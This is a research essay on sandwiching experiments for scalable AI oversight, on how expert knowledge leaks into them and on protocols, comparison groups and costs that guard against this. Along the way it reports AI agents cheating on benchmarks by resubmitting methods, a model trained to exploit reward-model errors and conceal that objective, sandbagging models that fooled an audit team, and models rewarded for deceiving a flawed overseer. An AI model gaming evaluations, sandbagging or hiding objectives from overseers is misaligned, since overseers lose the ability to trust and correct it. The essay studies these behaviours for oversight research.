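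Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a follow-up experiment with stricter safeguards, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents worked on standard safety benchmarks instead of weak supervision. They submitted trained models, never saw the test examples, and needed a monitor to approve their code before each run. Chen and colleagues still excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. One common trick was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This is the simplest case of the example of 20 equally good methods, because every submission is the same method.

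### A first attempt on a new task

Burns and colleagues checked their results against the true answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the 22 language tasks throughout the project. Holding out GPT-4 tests whether a method tuned on smaller models also works on a larger one, while holding out tasks tests whether it works beyond the tasks used during development. This is much better protection than testing on new questions from familiar tasks. But all 22 tasks were established language benchmarks in the same binary format, so a design choice that helps only on questions of that kind could also have improved results on the held-out half.

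Wen and colleagues' results show that fresh questions are not enough. Some of their agents' shortcuts also worked on test questions that were harder than the training data or came from different sources, because the same patterns were present. Wen and colleagues therefore advise others to test such methods on entirely new datasets.

They did this with two methods that agents had discovered on the chat data:

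| | Chat (development) | Mathematics (held out) | Coding (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | lower than 0.97 | 0.75 | below 0 |

The figures are values of performance gap recovered (PGR), and the held-out ones come from Anthropic's summary. The best method lost half its advantage on coding but still did twice as well there as the best human-tuned method. The second method made the strong model worse than its weak supervisor. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Testing on more chat questions could not have revealed this.

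These results are encouraging for the best method. However, while Wen and colleagues barred changes to the methods on the new datasets, they allowed tuning of the training settings. If that tuning used true labels, it was another leak. A strict first attempt would fix the settings in advance, or at least fix a rule for choosing them from weak labels alone.

They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect they applied it too crudely, because they used only the model's immediate choice between two replies and gave it no room to reason. They may be right, but they can only find out by trying again, and any success would then come from a repeated attempt.

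Held-out tasks are used up quickly in this way. If a method fails on contract law and the researchers revise it in response, contract law becomes a development task. Chen and colleagues tracked this carefully. They hid ten benchmarks from the agents, one for each kind of bad behaviour, and the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on all ten. Once the researchers had used these benchmarks to decide which methods to study further, they stopped treating them as a test of those methods and used a separate automated audit that had played no part in any choice.

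Even an untouched set of tasks gives limited assurance, because each task provides only one first attempt. A method that fails on a quarter of all tasks still has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding on ten out of ten. Asking more questions per task would measure the method's performance on those ten more precisely, but researchers need more tasks to learn how often it fails on new ones.

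## Expert knowledge already in the pretrained model

In the health example, participants are not allowed to open a medical textbook, but the model they question was trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read. Under a strict reading of the causal test, that research is a leak, just as a textbook would be. But participants could not draw medical knowledge out of a model trained without any. In their MMLU experiment, Bowman and colleagues expected the model to have subject knowledge that participants lacked but to be poor at putting it together, which would leave the participants something to contribute.

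The experiment needs a model that knows the subject, so a ban on all expert writing in pretraining would rule it out. It makes more sense to distinguish knowledge of the subject from examples of experts doing the task itself, which may make that knowledge artificially easy to elicit.

### Subject knowledge and examples of the task

A model that has read only a pharmacology textbook's explanation of how the kidneys clear a drug has to work out what it means for a patient with kidney disease who asks about a dose. If the model has also read thousands of web forum replies in which doctors answer such questions, it can continue a familiar pattern, and participants only need to get it to write the way the doctors did.

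Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Their models' pretraining text implicitly contained human supervision for many of the test tasks. For instance, it almost certainly included questions very similar to the simple science questions used in one task. Future models may have skills that no person has ever displayed in writing. Burns and colleagues expect such "latent" skills to be harder to elicit, which would make their own results too optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the pretraining text included similar text. If they are right, experiments in which participants can only talk to the model are especially vulnerable to leakage.

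Bowman and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their experiment of that kind. They note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had to some extent received supervised training for the task. They expect oversight to matter most when a model does something substantially different from what it was trained to do. Familiarity with exam questions would also have helped the model when it worked alone, so it doesn't obviously explain why participants did better than the model. But it may have made the model's answers to participants' questions more reliable than they would be on an unfamiliar task.

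The best measurement of the difference between descriptions and examples comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a study of rule-following. The researchers invented a task in which a model chooses which trading ship to send on a voyage, subject to a charter with seven clauses. They continued the pretraining of several models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on decisions that required only five of the clauses. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a copy not trained on the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the documents raised the score from 26 to 37 percent.

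Some of the documents showed models applying the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with the same amount of text that only described the clauses, the improvement shrank in both models, so the examples helped more than descriptions alone. But this result concerns whether a model follows a rule, and medical expertise involves much more than that.

Real text can mix general medical knowledge with answers to specific cases. Textbooks contain worked cases, and a forum reply may explain how kidneys work. Pretraining leakage is therefore a matter of degree, whereas a doctor either corrected the ratings or did not.

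### Leak or fair condition

The argument for treating task examples as a leak is based on the situation that sandwiching imitates, in which a model outperforms every expert. Such a model's best medical advice will not resemble anything a doctor has written. A method that succeeds today by getting the model to imitate a good doctor would then produce only a good doctor's advice and leave the model's additional knowledge unused.

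But future models will also have been trained on the textbooks and the forums, and their overseers can take advantage of this. The knowledge they need to elicit may be quite ordinary, such as whether the model thinks a claim is true. People often write about truth, mistakes and following instructions, so a model can learn these concepts from human text even if the text doesn't contain the answers. Burns and colleagues themselves rely on this idea when they argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. If this idea is right, an experiment that removed all human examples would be harder than the real problem.

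Under both arguments, the model needs subject knowledge. The arguments differ over whether people can get a true answer out of a model that was never trained on examples of people giving that kind of answer. An experiment could test this with two copies of a model that have the same subject knowledge, only one of which was trained on examples of experts doing the task. Participants would work with each copy, and researchers would compare the results with what that copy can do after training on correct answers.

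Suppose participants score 50 percent on their own. With the copy that has read examples, they score 80 percent, and its ceiling is 90 percent. With the other copy, they score 68 percent, and its ceiling is 86 percent. PGR is 0.75 with the first copy and 0.5 with the second, so a third of the apparent success depended on the examples. If the two values were equal, it would be fair to ignore pretraining leakage on that task. Each copy needs its own ceiling because the examples may also have taught the model something about the subject.

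### New questions and invented tasks

The easiest precaution is to use questions that experts wrote after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised the answers, but it was still trained on thousands of older questions like them, so this addresses contamination but not pretraining leakage. If the questions concern new discoveries, such as a drug unknown when the training data ended, the model may lack the knowledge that participants are supposed to draw out.

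New questions are more useful if no expert could have answered them when the training data ended. For example, participants could use a model to predict which of several clinical trials succeeded, using trials whose results came out after that date. The training data would include the earlier research but not the results. The results also provide the ground truth, so the score doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. However, luck affects whether a trial succeeds, so researchers would need many trials to tell good oversight from chance. The training data may also contain many expert predictions about other trials. Researchers would also need new questions once developers train the next model on newer text.

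Researchers can control much more if they invent the subject. Baines and colleagues used a fictional world so that associations from pretraining would not affect their results, and they built a second test around an imaginary version of Python. For a sandwiching experiment, researchers could invent the physiology of an imaginary animal, write its veterinary literature and train a model on it, without ever showing the literature to participants. If they wrote one version with worked cases and another without, they could run the comparison between two copies directly.

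The model would still have learned how real vets give advice, and could apply that pattern to the imaginary animal. Knowledge from a few million words of synthetic text may also behave differently from knowledge that appears in many forms across the web. Baines and colleagues found their models' behaviour easy to disturb. After fine-tuning on decisions that suited both the charter and the pursuit of profit, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90 percent of cases where the two conflicted. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, this fell to 13 percent, although the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation. Participants who relied on such a model's description of the rules would misjudge how it would act.

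### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to remove text before training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to find medical words and word fragments in a large collection of web text, and prevented models from learning to predict them. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in other subjects, including biology, did not noticeably decline. The researchers had fine-tuned these models on multiple-choice questions from a range of subjects, so familiarity with the format was not enough to pass a medical exam.

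Removing all medical knowledge from the model doesn't suit a sandwiching experiment, because participants would have none to draw out. The experiment needs a filter that removes doctors' replies to patients but keeps the physiology. Filtering individual words might work better than discarding whole documents, because explanations and examples often appear on the same page. In Rathi and Radford's tests, word filtering reduced the model's medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to its biology ability.

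Even a good filter would leave some examples behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional snippets of the language. A model might likewise learn to give medical advice from a few surviving consultations. It would also have been trained on lawyers' replies to clients and mechanics' replies to drivers, and could apply the same pattern to medicine. Filtering also requires training a model from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that even their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the exams to be informative, so researchers would need a large budget to train a filtered model that has more medical knowledge than lay people.

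*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to dangerous biology out of training data and released models trained with and without the filtering. Comparing such models could help detect leaks through other channels. If participants did just as well with the filtered model, their correct answers must have come from somewhere else, such as their instructions, the feedback or their own knowledge. The comparison cannot show how much examples of the task contribute, because filtering a whole subject removes the examples along with the knowledge.

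### Skills that nobody demonstrated

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on a skill that the strong model had not learned from human examples. The strong models were two versions of DINO, an image system that learns from pictures without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures, and the researchers used these labels to train a simple classifier on DINO's internal activity. They then tested it on 10,000 other pictures:

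| | Smaller DINO model | Larger DINO model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (weak supervisor) | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| DINO with AlexNet's labels | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| DINO with true labels | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The first three rows show the percentage of pictures classified correctly. Both models did better than their supervisor, so weak supervision can bring out a skill even when pretraining contained no labelled examples of it. The PGR values are also similar to those on language tasks, where GPT-4 typically recovered half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much pretraining leakage inflated the language results, because so much else differs between the experiments. People can also easily name the object in a picture, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills beyond human ability.

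Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems may be better test cases. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model can therefore gain skills by trial and error instead of copying them from people. Burns and colleagues name reinforcement learning as one way future models may acquire latent skills, so a model trained this way should resemble those models more closely than one trained only on text.

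How far this weakens the objection depends on how much of the skill is new. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solve at least as many problems as their further-trained versions. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce, which it may have learned from people. The finding concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and it may not hold for models trained since then with heavier reinforcement learning. Researchers could check a particular model by giving its pretrained version many attempts at each problem and keeping only the problems it never solves.

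The automatic check can also leak expert knowledge into the training, for example by comparing the model's answers with solutions that mathematicians wrote. Checking answers with a program that verifies each step of a proof, or against the rules of a game, avoids this. Participants must not have access to the check, because with it they would not need to oversee the model. They might, for instance, have to find out from the model which of two proofs contains a gap, and the researchers would run the proof checker only after the participants had finished.

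### Elicitation without labels

Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out what a pretrained model knows without giving it any labels. It is useful for studying pretraining leakage because, without participants' ratings or expert labels, nearly everything the method gets right has to come from pretraining.

Wen and colleagues' algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark claims as true or false. ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

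score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, ICM shows the model all the labels except one, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing label, and adds up the results for every example. The total is high if the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model recognises. The researchers choose α, which sets how much mutual predictability counts in the overall score. A second term penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked correct. Without this term, the algorithm could get a high score by calling every claim true.

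There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It starts with a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others. It then fixes any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often after a large fall or late in the search. This helps it to escape from bad early labels.

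Researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt. Wen and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 (true) |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (true) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers) |
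| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (true) |

On the last task, people were right only about 60 percent of the time, so the model is better at it than ordinary readers, and no expert demonstrated the skill. But bloggers often mention their own sex, so the pretraining text probably contained many effectively labelled examples. The model could therefore outperform people without the skill being latent.

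Wen and colleagues think contamination is unlikely to explain their results. One of their reasons is that the models did little better than chance on the first three tasks when asked directly. This is weak evidence against pretraining leakage, since a model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions and still not recognise the task from an unfamiliar prompt.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this was part of the explanation. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which led models to predict a number. With a corrected prompt, a single Alpaca example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples, even though a random label can't have taught it what makes a reply helpful. On the blog task, accuracy was about 75 percent with no examples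 and 78 percent with many correctly labelled ones, so there was little left to elicit.

They also found that much simpler methods than ICM, such as feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples, closed most of the gap to true labels. However, the true-label baseline was weak. When they used over ten times as many training examples on the mathematics and Alpaca tasks, fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

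ICM proved hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with the original settings, and the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed the true answers to know when to stop at the peak, as with the early stopping that Burns and colleagues called cheating.

They also found a possible leak in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. A model that correctly labels one obviously false answer can therefore use the rule to label several others false. This gives the model part of the answer key even though the data contain no labels. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the result.

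### Concepts the model already finds prominent

ICM works only if the concept the researchers want is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. This limit is reasonable for matters of taste, where participants should supply the goal, but it is a more serious problem if the model has factual knowledge that is not prominent.

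When researchers trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge replies, 5,000 human labels gave better results on average than ICM labels. Most of the judges scored near chance on two difficult sets of questions, but the one trained on human labels reached 66 percent. Even so, an assistant trained with the ICM judge did as well on average as one trained with the human-supervised judge. It was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

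In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more prominent than the truth. They tested several methods that read a model's internal activity and one that feeds a model's answers back to it, which uses less compute than ICM, but they didn't run ICM itself. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

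Human beliefs could cause the same kind of failure in a sandwiching experiment. If a model's training data contains many claims that herbal remedies are safe, labels that call them all safe may be very consistent with each other. Where doctors have written corrections, the model may have learned a competing idea of what is true, and elicitation may find it. But if the model has discovered something no doctor knows, its training data will contain only the mistaken belief. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge.

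*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to people's opinions, with uneven results. ICM labels performed about as well as true labels on all four datasets. On a set of international survey questions, for example, accuracy was 71.7 percent with ICM labels and 71.2 percent with true labels. But the method helped considerably with opinions from Turkey and Jordan, produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and made the results for Brazil worse. The model's pretraining data may have contained less about opinions in some countries than in others, though these results can't establish that.

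*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that methods like ICM are unsupervised in themselves but "semi-supervised" as part of the full training pipeline. Reporting that a method used no expert labels can therefore be misleading, because this rules out leaks through the labels, but the model's pretraining data may still have included experts' examples from the web.

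## Protocols that keep experts out

An experiment needs precautions against every channel at once, because expert knowledge can still get through any that is left open. Bowman and colleagues provide the core of a protocol, in which participants work without help from experts until the experts judge the result, but they don't specify how to keep the two groups apart.

Auditing games offer some practical experience. One team hides a flaw in a model and another team looks for it, so the game works only if the first team keeps its secret. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game that Anthropic ran. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

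### The protocol in order

The following protocol combines published steps with others that follow from the argument for the exclusion rule. Each step notes where it comes from.

1. Fix the task and the scoring. Before work starts, the researchers write down the task, the comparison groups, the materials participants may use and the result that would count as success. *Source: inferred, though Taylor and colleagues set numerical winning conditions for their game.*
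2. Separate the people. Nobody who holds the experts' answers designs the method, trains the participants' model or takes part. *Source: Bowman and colleagues bar experts from helping participants, and Wentworth bars them from training. Extending the bar to the people who design the method is inferred.*
3. Log every contact. A referee who belongs to neither side passes on any necessary messages and keeps a record of them. *Source: Taylor and colleagues had a referee and required people to disclose any exposure to secret information. The full log is inferred.*
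4. Let participants declare when they are done. They also state how accurate they expect their results to be. *Source: the first part is the end of Bowman and colleagues' inner loop. Asking for a forecast is inferred from their goal of justified confidence.*
5. Freeze the model and the method. The researchers store the model, prompts, instructions and settings, and change nothing afterwards. *Source: inferred.*
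6. Evaluate once. The experts mark the results without knowing which group produced them. *Source: Bowman and colleagues bring experts in at the end. The single verdict and the blind marking are inferred.*
7. Use a new task for the next cycle. *Source: inferred from Bowman and colleagues' aim of a technique that works on the first attempt across many tasks.*

Participants can still practise beforehand on another task. The protocol can't remove expert writing from the model's pretraining data. Avoiding that source of leakage would require a model trained on filtered data or a task about an invented subject.

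Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots. Under this protocol, a participant who suspects an error can't ask a doctor about it, because even the reply "that question is fine" may reveal something about the answer. The referee can record the complaint, and the researchers can drop faulty questions for every group at the end, using a rule they set in advance.

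Payment can also leak answers, since a bonus after each question shows who got it right. Researchers who want to offer a bonus should pay it after the whole experiment. Bowman and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, though they report that everyone made a serious effort. The barrier also has to cover contractors. Surge AI qualified and trained Bowman and colleagues' participants, and a firm in that position could pass on expert knowledge if it used the answer key to coach people.

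### Comparison groups

A score for people working with a model means little by itself. Suppose researchers test lay people on medical questions and get these invented results:

| Group | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 57 |
| Model alone | 65 |
| People with the model | 75 |
| People with the model and a known amount of expert help | 80 |
| Doctors supervising a separate copy of the model | 90 |

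The first two groups show how well people and the model each do alone. If people with the model scored 65, they might just be copying its answers. The researchers should choose the prompt for the model alone before the evaluation, since a careless prompt would make the participants look better by comparison.

The doctors' group sets the ceiling. In this example, participants closed (75 − 65) / (90 − 65) = 0.4 of the gap between the model alone and expert supervision. The doctors need their own copy of the model, and none of its output may reach the participants' copy. One commenter on Cotra's proposal suggested comparing a model with the average family doctor, whom most people would consult, rather than with a leading specialist. A leading specialist would probably raise the ceiling and lower the same participants' result, so researchers have to choose the comparison group in advance.

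Zhou and colleagues studied non-experts specifying a website. They define the effect of an oversight method as the gap between non-expert and expert supervision, but in practice they score how close the finished document comes to what the user intended. The two measures agree only if expert supervision would produce a perfect document. Otherwise, some of the shortfall comes from the model's limits, and measuring how much requires a separate ceiling.

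A study of an oversight protocol such as debate also needs a comparison group that simply talks to the model. *Confirmation bias* calls this open consultancy and reports two studies in which the groups that got extra assistance had no overall advantage over it. The paper adds that, as of July 2025, no published test was known in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Earlier experiments compared debate with a consultant that had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. This lowered the score debate had to beat, since Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40 percent of cases.

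**The group with known help** measures how much a leak would raise scores. Its members might see the correct answer after each question, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did, while everything else stays the same. In the example, seeing the answers adds 5 points and raises the share of the gap closed from 0.4 to 0.6. A reader could then guess how much similar feedback had inflated another study's result.

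The help can also be training data. In the second phase of their game, Taylor and colleagues let the team looking for flaws train each model on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. They wanted to imitate evaluators who can write only a few examples by hand. A sandwiching experiment could compare results with zero, one and sixteen demonstrations from a doctor.

If the known help makes no difference, that kind of leak may have little effect on this task, or the supposedly clean group may already have had the same information. The log of contacts can help show which. The comparison also provides no evidence about other kinds of leak, such as a rubric that a doctor quietly improved.

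### Cotra's test across domains

Every group in the table works on one task, but the purpose of a sandwiching experiment is to learn about models that outperform every expert. To extend the evidence, Cotra proposed that researchers build tools to help the less capable group without using the more capable group's expertise, and try similar tools in several domains and with people of different ability levels. If the tools kept working, she saw no particular reason to expect them to fail once models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.

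Like held-out tasks, testing across domains helps expose absorbed expertise. Testing across ability levels shows whether a method depends on people who can nearly do the task themselves. Suppose the model could score 90 percent under expert supervision, and researchers try one tool with three groups who score 80, 65 and 50 percent on their own. If the tool closes 0.6 of the gap to 90 percent for every group, it seems to work equally well when people know much less than the model. If it closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, it is already failing as the gap widens, and there is little reason to trust it with a model that is further ahead.

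The argument covers only models slightly more capable than the best people. A model far beyond them might make errors of a kind that no group in the experiment had seen. The argument also assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't change as it becomes more capable. Cotra acknowledged that her proposal did not directly address a model that behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained. She hoped that researchers would see milder versions of this behaviour first and learn from them.

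### The auditing game as an information barrier

In Anthropic's game, one team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. The team first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The finished model also exploited the other five, which is evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The team also trained it to hide this tendency.

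Four other teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, investigated the model. Three had access to its training data, and all three succeeded by finding some of the invented documents, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and failed after more than 70 hours, so the task was not trivial. The team that had trained the model graded the reports.

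Marks and colleagues limited outside help as well as direct contact. Investigators could not use other data, partly because a comparison with Anthropic's real training data would have revealed what was unusual. The researchers also did not tell investigators that they would measure the time to a key discovery, since that would have revealed that there was one. A sandwiching experiment can leak information in the same way. If participants learn that the score counts only dangerous drug combinations, they know to look for those.

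The game also shows how easily a barrier comes under strain:

- One investigator found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team had woken up in California. The organisers split the team in two, with anyone who had seen the solution on one side.
- Three teams made so much progress in the open-ended first phase that the organisers gave them the second phase's clue early.
- The supplied data contained leftovers from the training process. A tag that should have been removed remained in 44 of about 70,000 examples, and the invented documents kept reusing the same fictional names. Teams used both as clues, though Marks and colleagues don't think either was decisive.
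- The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour. The fastest investigator ran sentences based on this phrase through the model and looked at which internal features became active. The second sentence led to the documents.

The most useful lesson for sandwiching is that the materials need as much attention as the people. Nobody told the fastest investigator the secret, but the instructions contained a useful search term. Someone outside the project should therefore check the instructions and data for traces of the experts' answers before participants see them. Researchers also need a plan for any participant who is exposed to leaked information. They can move her to a separate group, as Anthropic did, but they should analyse that group's results separately.

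Taylor and colleagues first ran a trial game to test the handover and look for gaps in the barrier. The searching team had 40 hours for the trial, 160 for the first phase of the real game and 80 for the second. It learned its results after the trial but not between the two phases. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, but this model was one of the two that were sandbagging. Correcting the team then would have hidden how misplaced its confidence was.

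After seeing the first phase's results, the organisers decided to allow training methods in the second phase. This is a leak by the causal test, since different results might have led them to offer different tools. A sandwiching experiment can avoid this leak by setting the schedule of tools in advance.

These games are only partly comparable to sandwiching. A small team had invented the secret in each game, so few people had to be kept apart from the investigators. Medical knowledge, by contrast, is widely available, and participants who work at home could look it up. The investigators were also skilled AI researchers, so the games test whether information can be kept from participants but provide little evidence about what non-experts can do without it.

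### Replacing people with models

In 2022, Samuel Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiment with people, discussed replacing the non-experts with a deliberately weakened model, which he called artificial sandwiching. A model can't consult a library unless researchers give it access. In one of his examples, a small model judges a debate about exam questions between two larger models. In another, a model that can read only short texts questions one that can read a whole document, allowing for the possibility that the answers are inconsistent or untrustworthy.

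Bowman's main reason for artificial sandwiching was speed, since researchers could try a new strategy on models in a few hours instead of several weeks. Artificial sandwiching also makes leaks easier to study. Researchers can store everything the weak model receives and rerun the experiment with one input changed, whereas a human participant would remember the first run. They could even carry out the causal test literally, by changing the experts' answers and checking whether anything the weak model receives changes too. The weak model may still have learned more about medicine in pretraining than the researchers intended, and the stored inputs wouldn't show this.

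Bowman did not expect the method to serve every purpose of sandwiching, because it gives researchers no practice in working with people and doesn't show them the kinds of misalignment that arise between people and models. He also thought researchers might have to deliberately give the two models conflicting aims, as debate does by assigning one side a wrong answer.

Commenters disagreed about what was missing. One thought the interesting part of sandwiching was getting a person's goal into the model, which debates over multiple-choice questions avoid. He suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and letting it interact with the large one until a slightly modified version of the large model carried out that goal. This would keep a version of the participants' role, but a written goal is much more definite than what people bring to a conversation, since they may not know exactly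 what they want until they see an answer they dislike.

Another commenter proposed using chess, with a strong program as the expert and a copy of it that sometimes recommends bad moves as the assistant. A weak player would try to improve with the assistant's help, without knowing when to distrust it. The bad moves could be random or come from a program trained to lose in subtle ways. The commenter worried that this reduced the problem to learning from a noisy signal, and Bowman was unsure whether that was a hard problem specific to alignment. Another problem is that the expert and the assistant, as copies of one program, share blind spots, so the expert would approve any mistake they both make.

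### A flawed overseer and a reference overseer

Another experiment replaces both the non-expert and the expert with short computer programs. In a simplified version of the party game Codenames, a language model gives a one-word clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The model's true score is the number of good words guessed.

During training, an overseer program predicts this score. The reference overseer predicts it accurately. The flawed overseers have specific weaknesses, such as ignoring some of the four bad words. The researchers could therefore check whether a method compensates for a particular weakness:

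- In the consultancy method, the model lists the words its clue is meant to suggest. The overseer no longer has to search through all the good words, so this method compensates for laziness.
- In the critique method, a second model names a bad word that it claims the guesser will pick too early. The overseer no longer has to search through the bad words, so this method compensates for overlooking some of them.
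- Neither method helps if the overseer's final judgments are biased.

The researchers acknowledge that these results follow directly from how they wrote the programs. The results are more useful as an argument about mechanisms. A claim that a method will carry over to real tasks is stronger if researchers can say which human weakness the method compensates for and why it would also do so in those tasks.

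The researchers also rewarded the model for deceiving the overseer:

reward = F + α × (F − R)

F is the flawed overseer's score, R is the reference overseer's score, and α sets the strength of the incentive. If α is 0.5, a clue that both overseers score at 4 earns a reward of 4, but one that the flawed overseer scores at 4 and the reference overseer at 2 earns 5. The model is therefore rewarded for finding clues that the flawed overseer scores higher than the reference overseer does.

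With direct scoring and an overseer that ignored one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 reduced the true score by about 0.65 words per game. The overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, so an overseer relying on its own scores would hardly have noticed. Consultancy was harder to exploit. Reducing the true score by about 0.3 required a stronger flaw and an incentive of 0.75.

The incentive breaks the exclusion rule because the reference overseer's score, R, affects the training. But R has a negative sign, so the leak pushes the model away from what the expert would approve. A method that still performs well has passed a harder test than it would have without the leak. Researchers could use the same idea with people, as long as they keep this adversarial model separate from the one in the main experiment.

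The simulated flaws are much simpler than human error. A program that ignores two words always ignores them, but a person may miss a warning when tired that they would otherwise notice, or trust an answer because it sounds confident. Simulations are therefore useful for discarding weak methods and finding gaps in a barrier before a trial with people, but they can't replace that trial.

### A full design with sample sizes and costs

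In a medical version of the protocol, participants can talk to a model but can't retrain it. Doctors write 200 new short-answer questions, because multiple-choice options would make guessing easier. The doctors seal the answers until every participant has finished. Each participant answers 20 of the questions, drawn at random.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires roughly this many independent answers in each group:

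n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each group needs about 325 independent answers to distinguish 65 percent from 75 percent. But answers from the same person are not independent, since some people are better than others. If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 635 answers, or 32 people.

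Measuring a leak takes more people because the difference in accuracy is smaller. If seeing the correct answers raises accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, n is about 1,090, and each of the two groups needs 107 people after the same correction.

Asking many people a few questions each is much better than asking a few people many questions. Bowman and colleagues had four participants answer 100 questions each. If answers from the same participant had a correlation of 0.05, those 400 answers would provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. However, people who answer only 20 questions have less time to become skilled, so the design includes practice on another task.

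Bowman and colleagues report that Surge paid at least $20 an hour. The other rates and all the times below are assumptions. Each person who works with the model spends 8 hours on instructions, practice and the 20 questions, and each person who works alone spends 4:

| Item | Total hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write and check 200 questions | 300 | $150 | $45,000 |
| 32 people alone | 128 | $20 | $2,560 |
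| 107 people with the model | 856 | $20 | $17,120 |
| 107 people with the model who see the answers | 856 | $20 | $17,120 |
| 20 doctors with a separate copy | 160 | $150 | $24,000 |
| Referee | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | | $110,800 |

The model can answer all 200 questions alone many times at little cost. The table leaves out computing, pilots and the researchers' own salaries.

Doctors account for about 62 percent of the total cost, even though they contribute nothing to the participants' result. Measuring the leak costs about $29,000, because without that comparison the researchers could drop one group of 107 and reduce the other to 32. Including a group that deliberately breaks the rules may be worth the expense, because one such measurement could help people interpret many cheaper studies that showed participants the answers.

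More participants can't make up for a small set of questions. If the benefit of working with the model varies between questions with a standard deviation of 35 points, an experiment with 200 questions can estimate the average benefit only to within about 5 points, however many people answer them.

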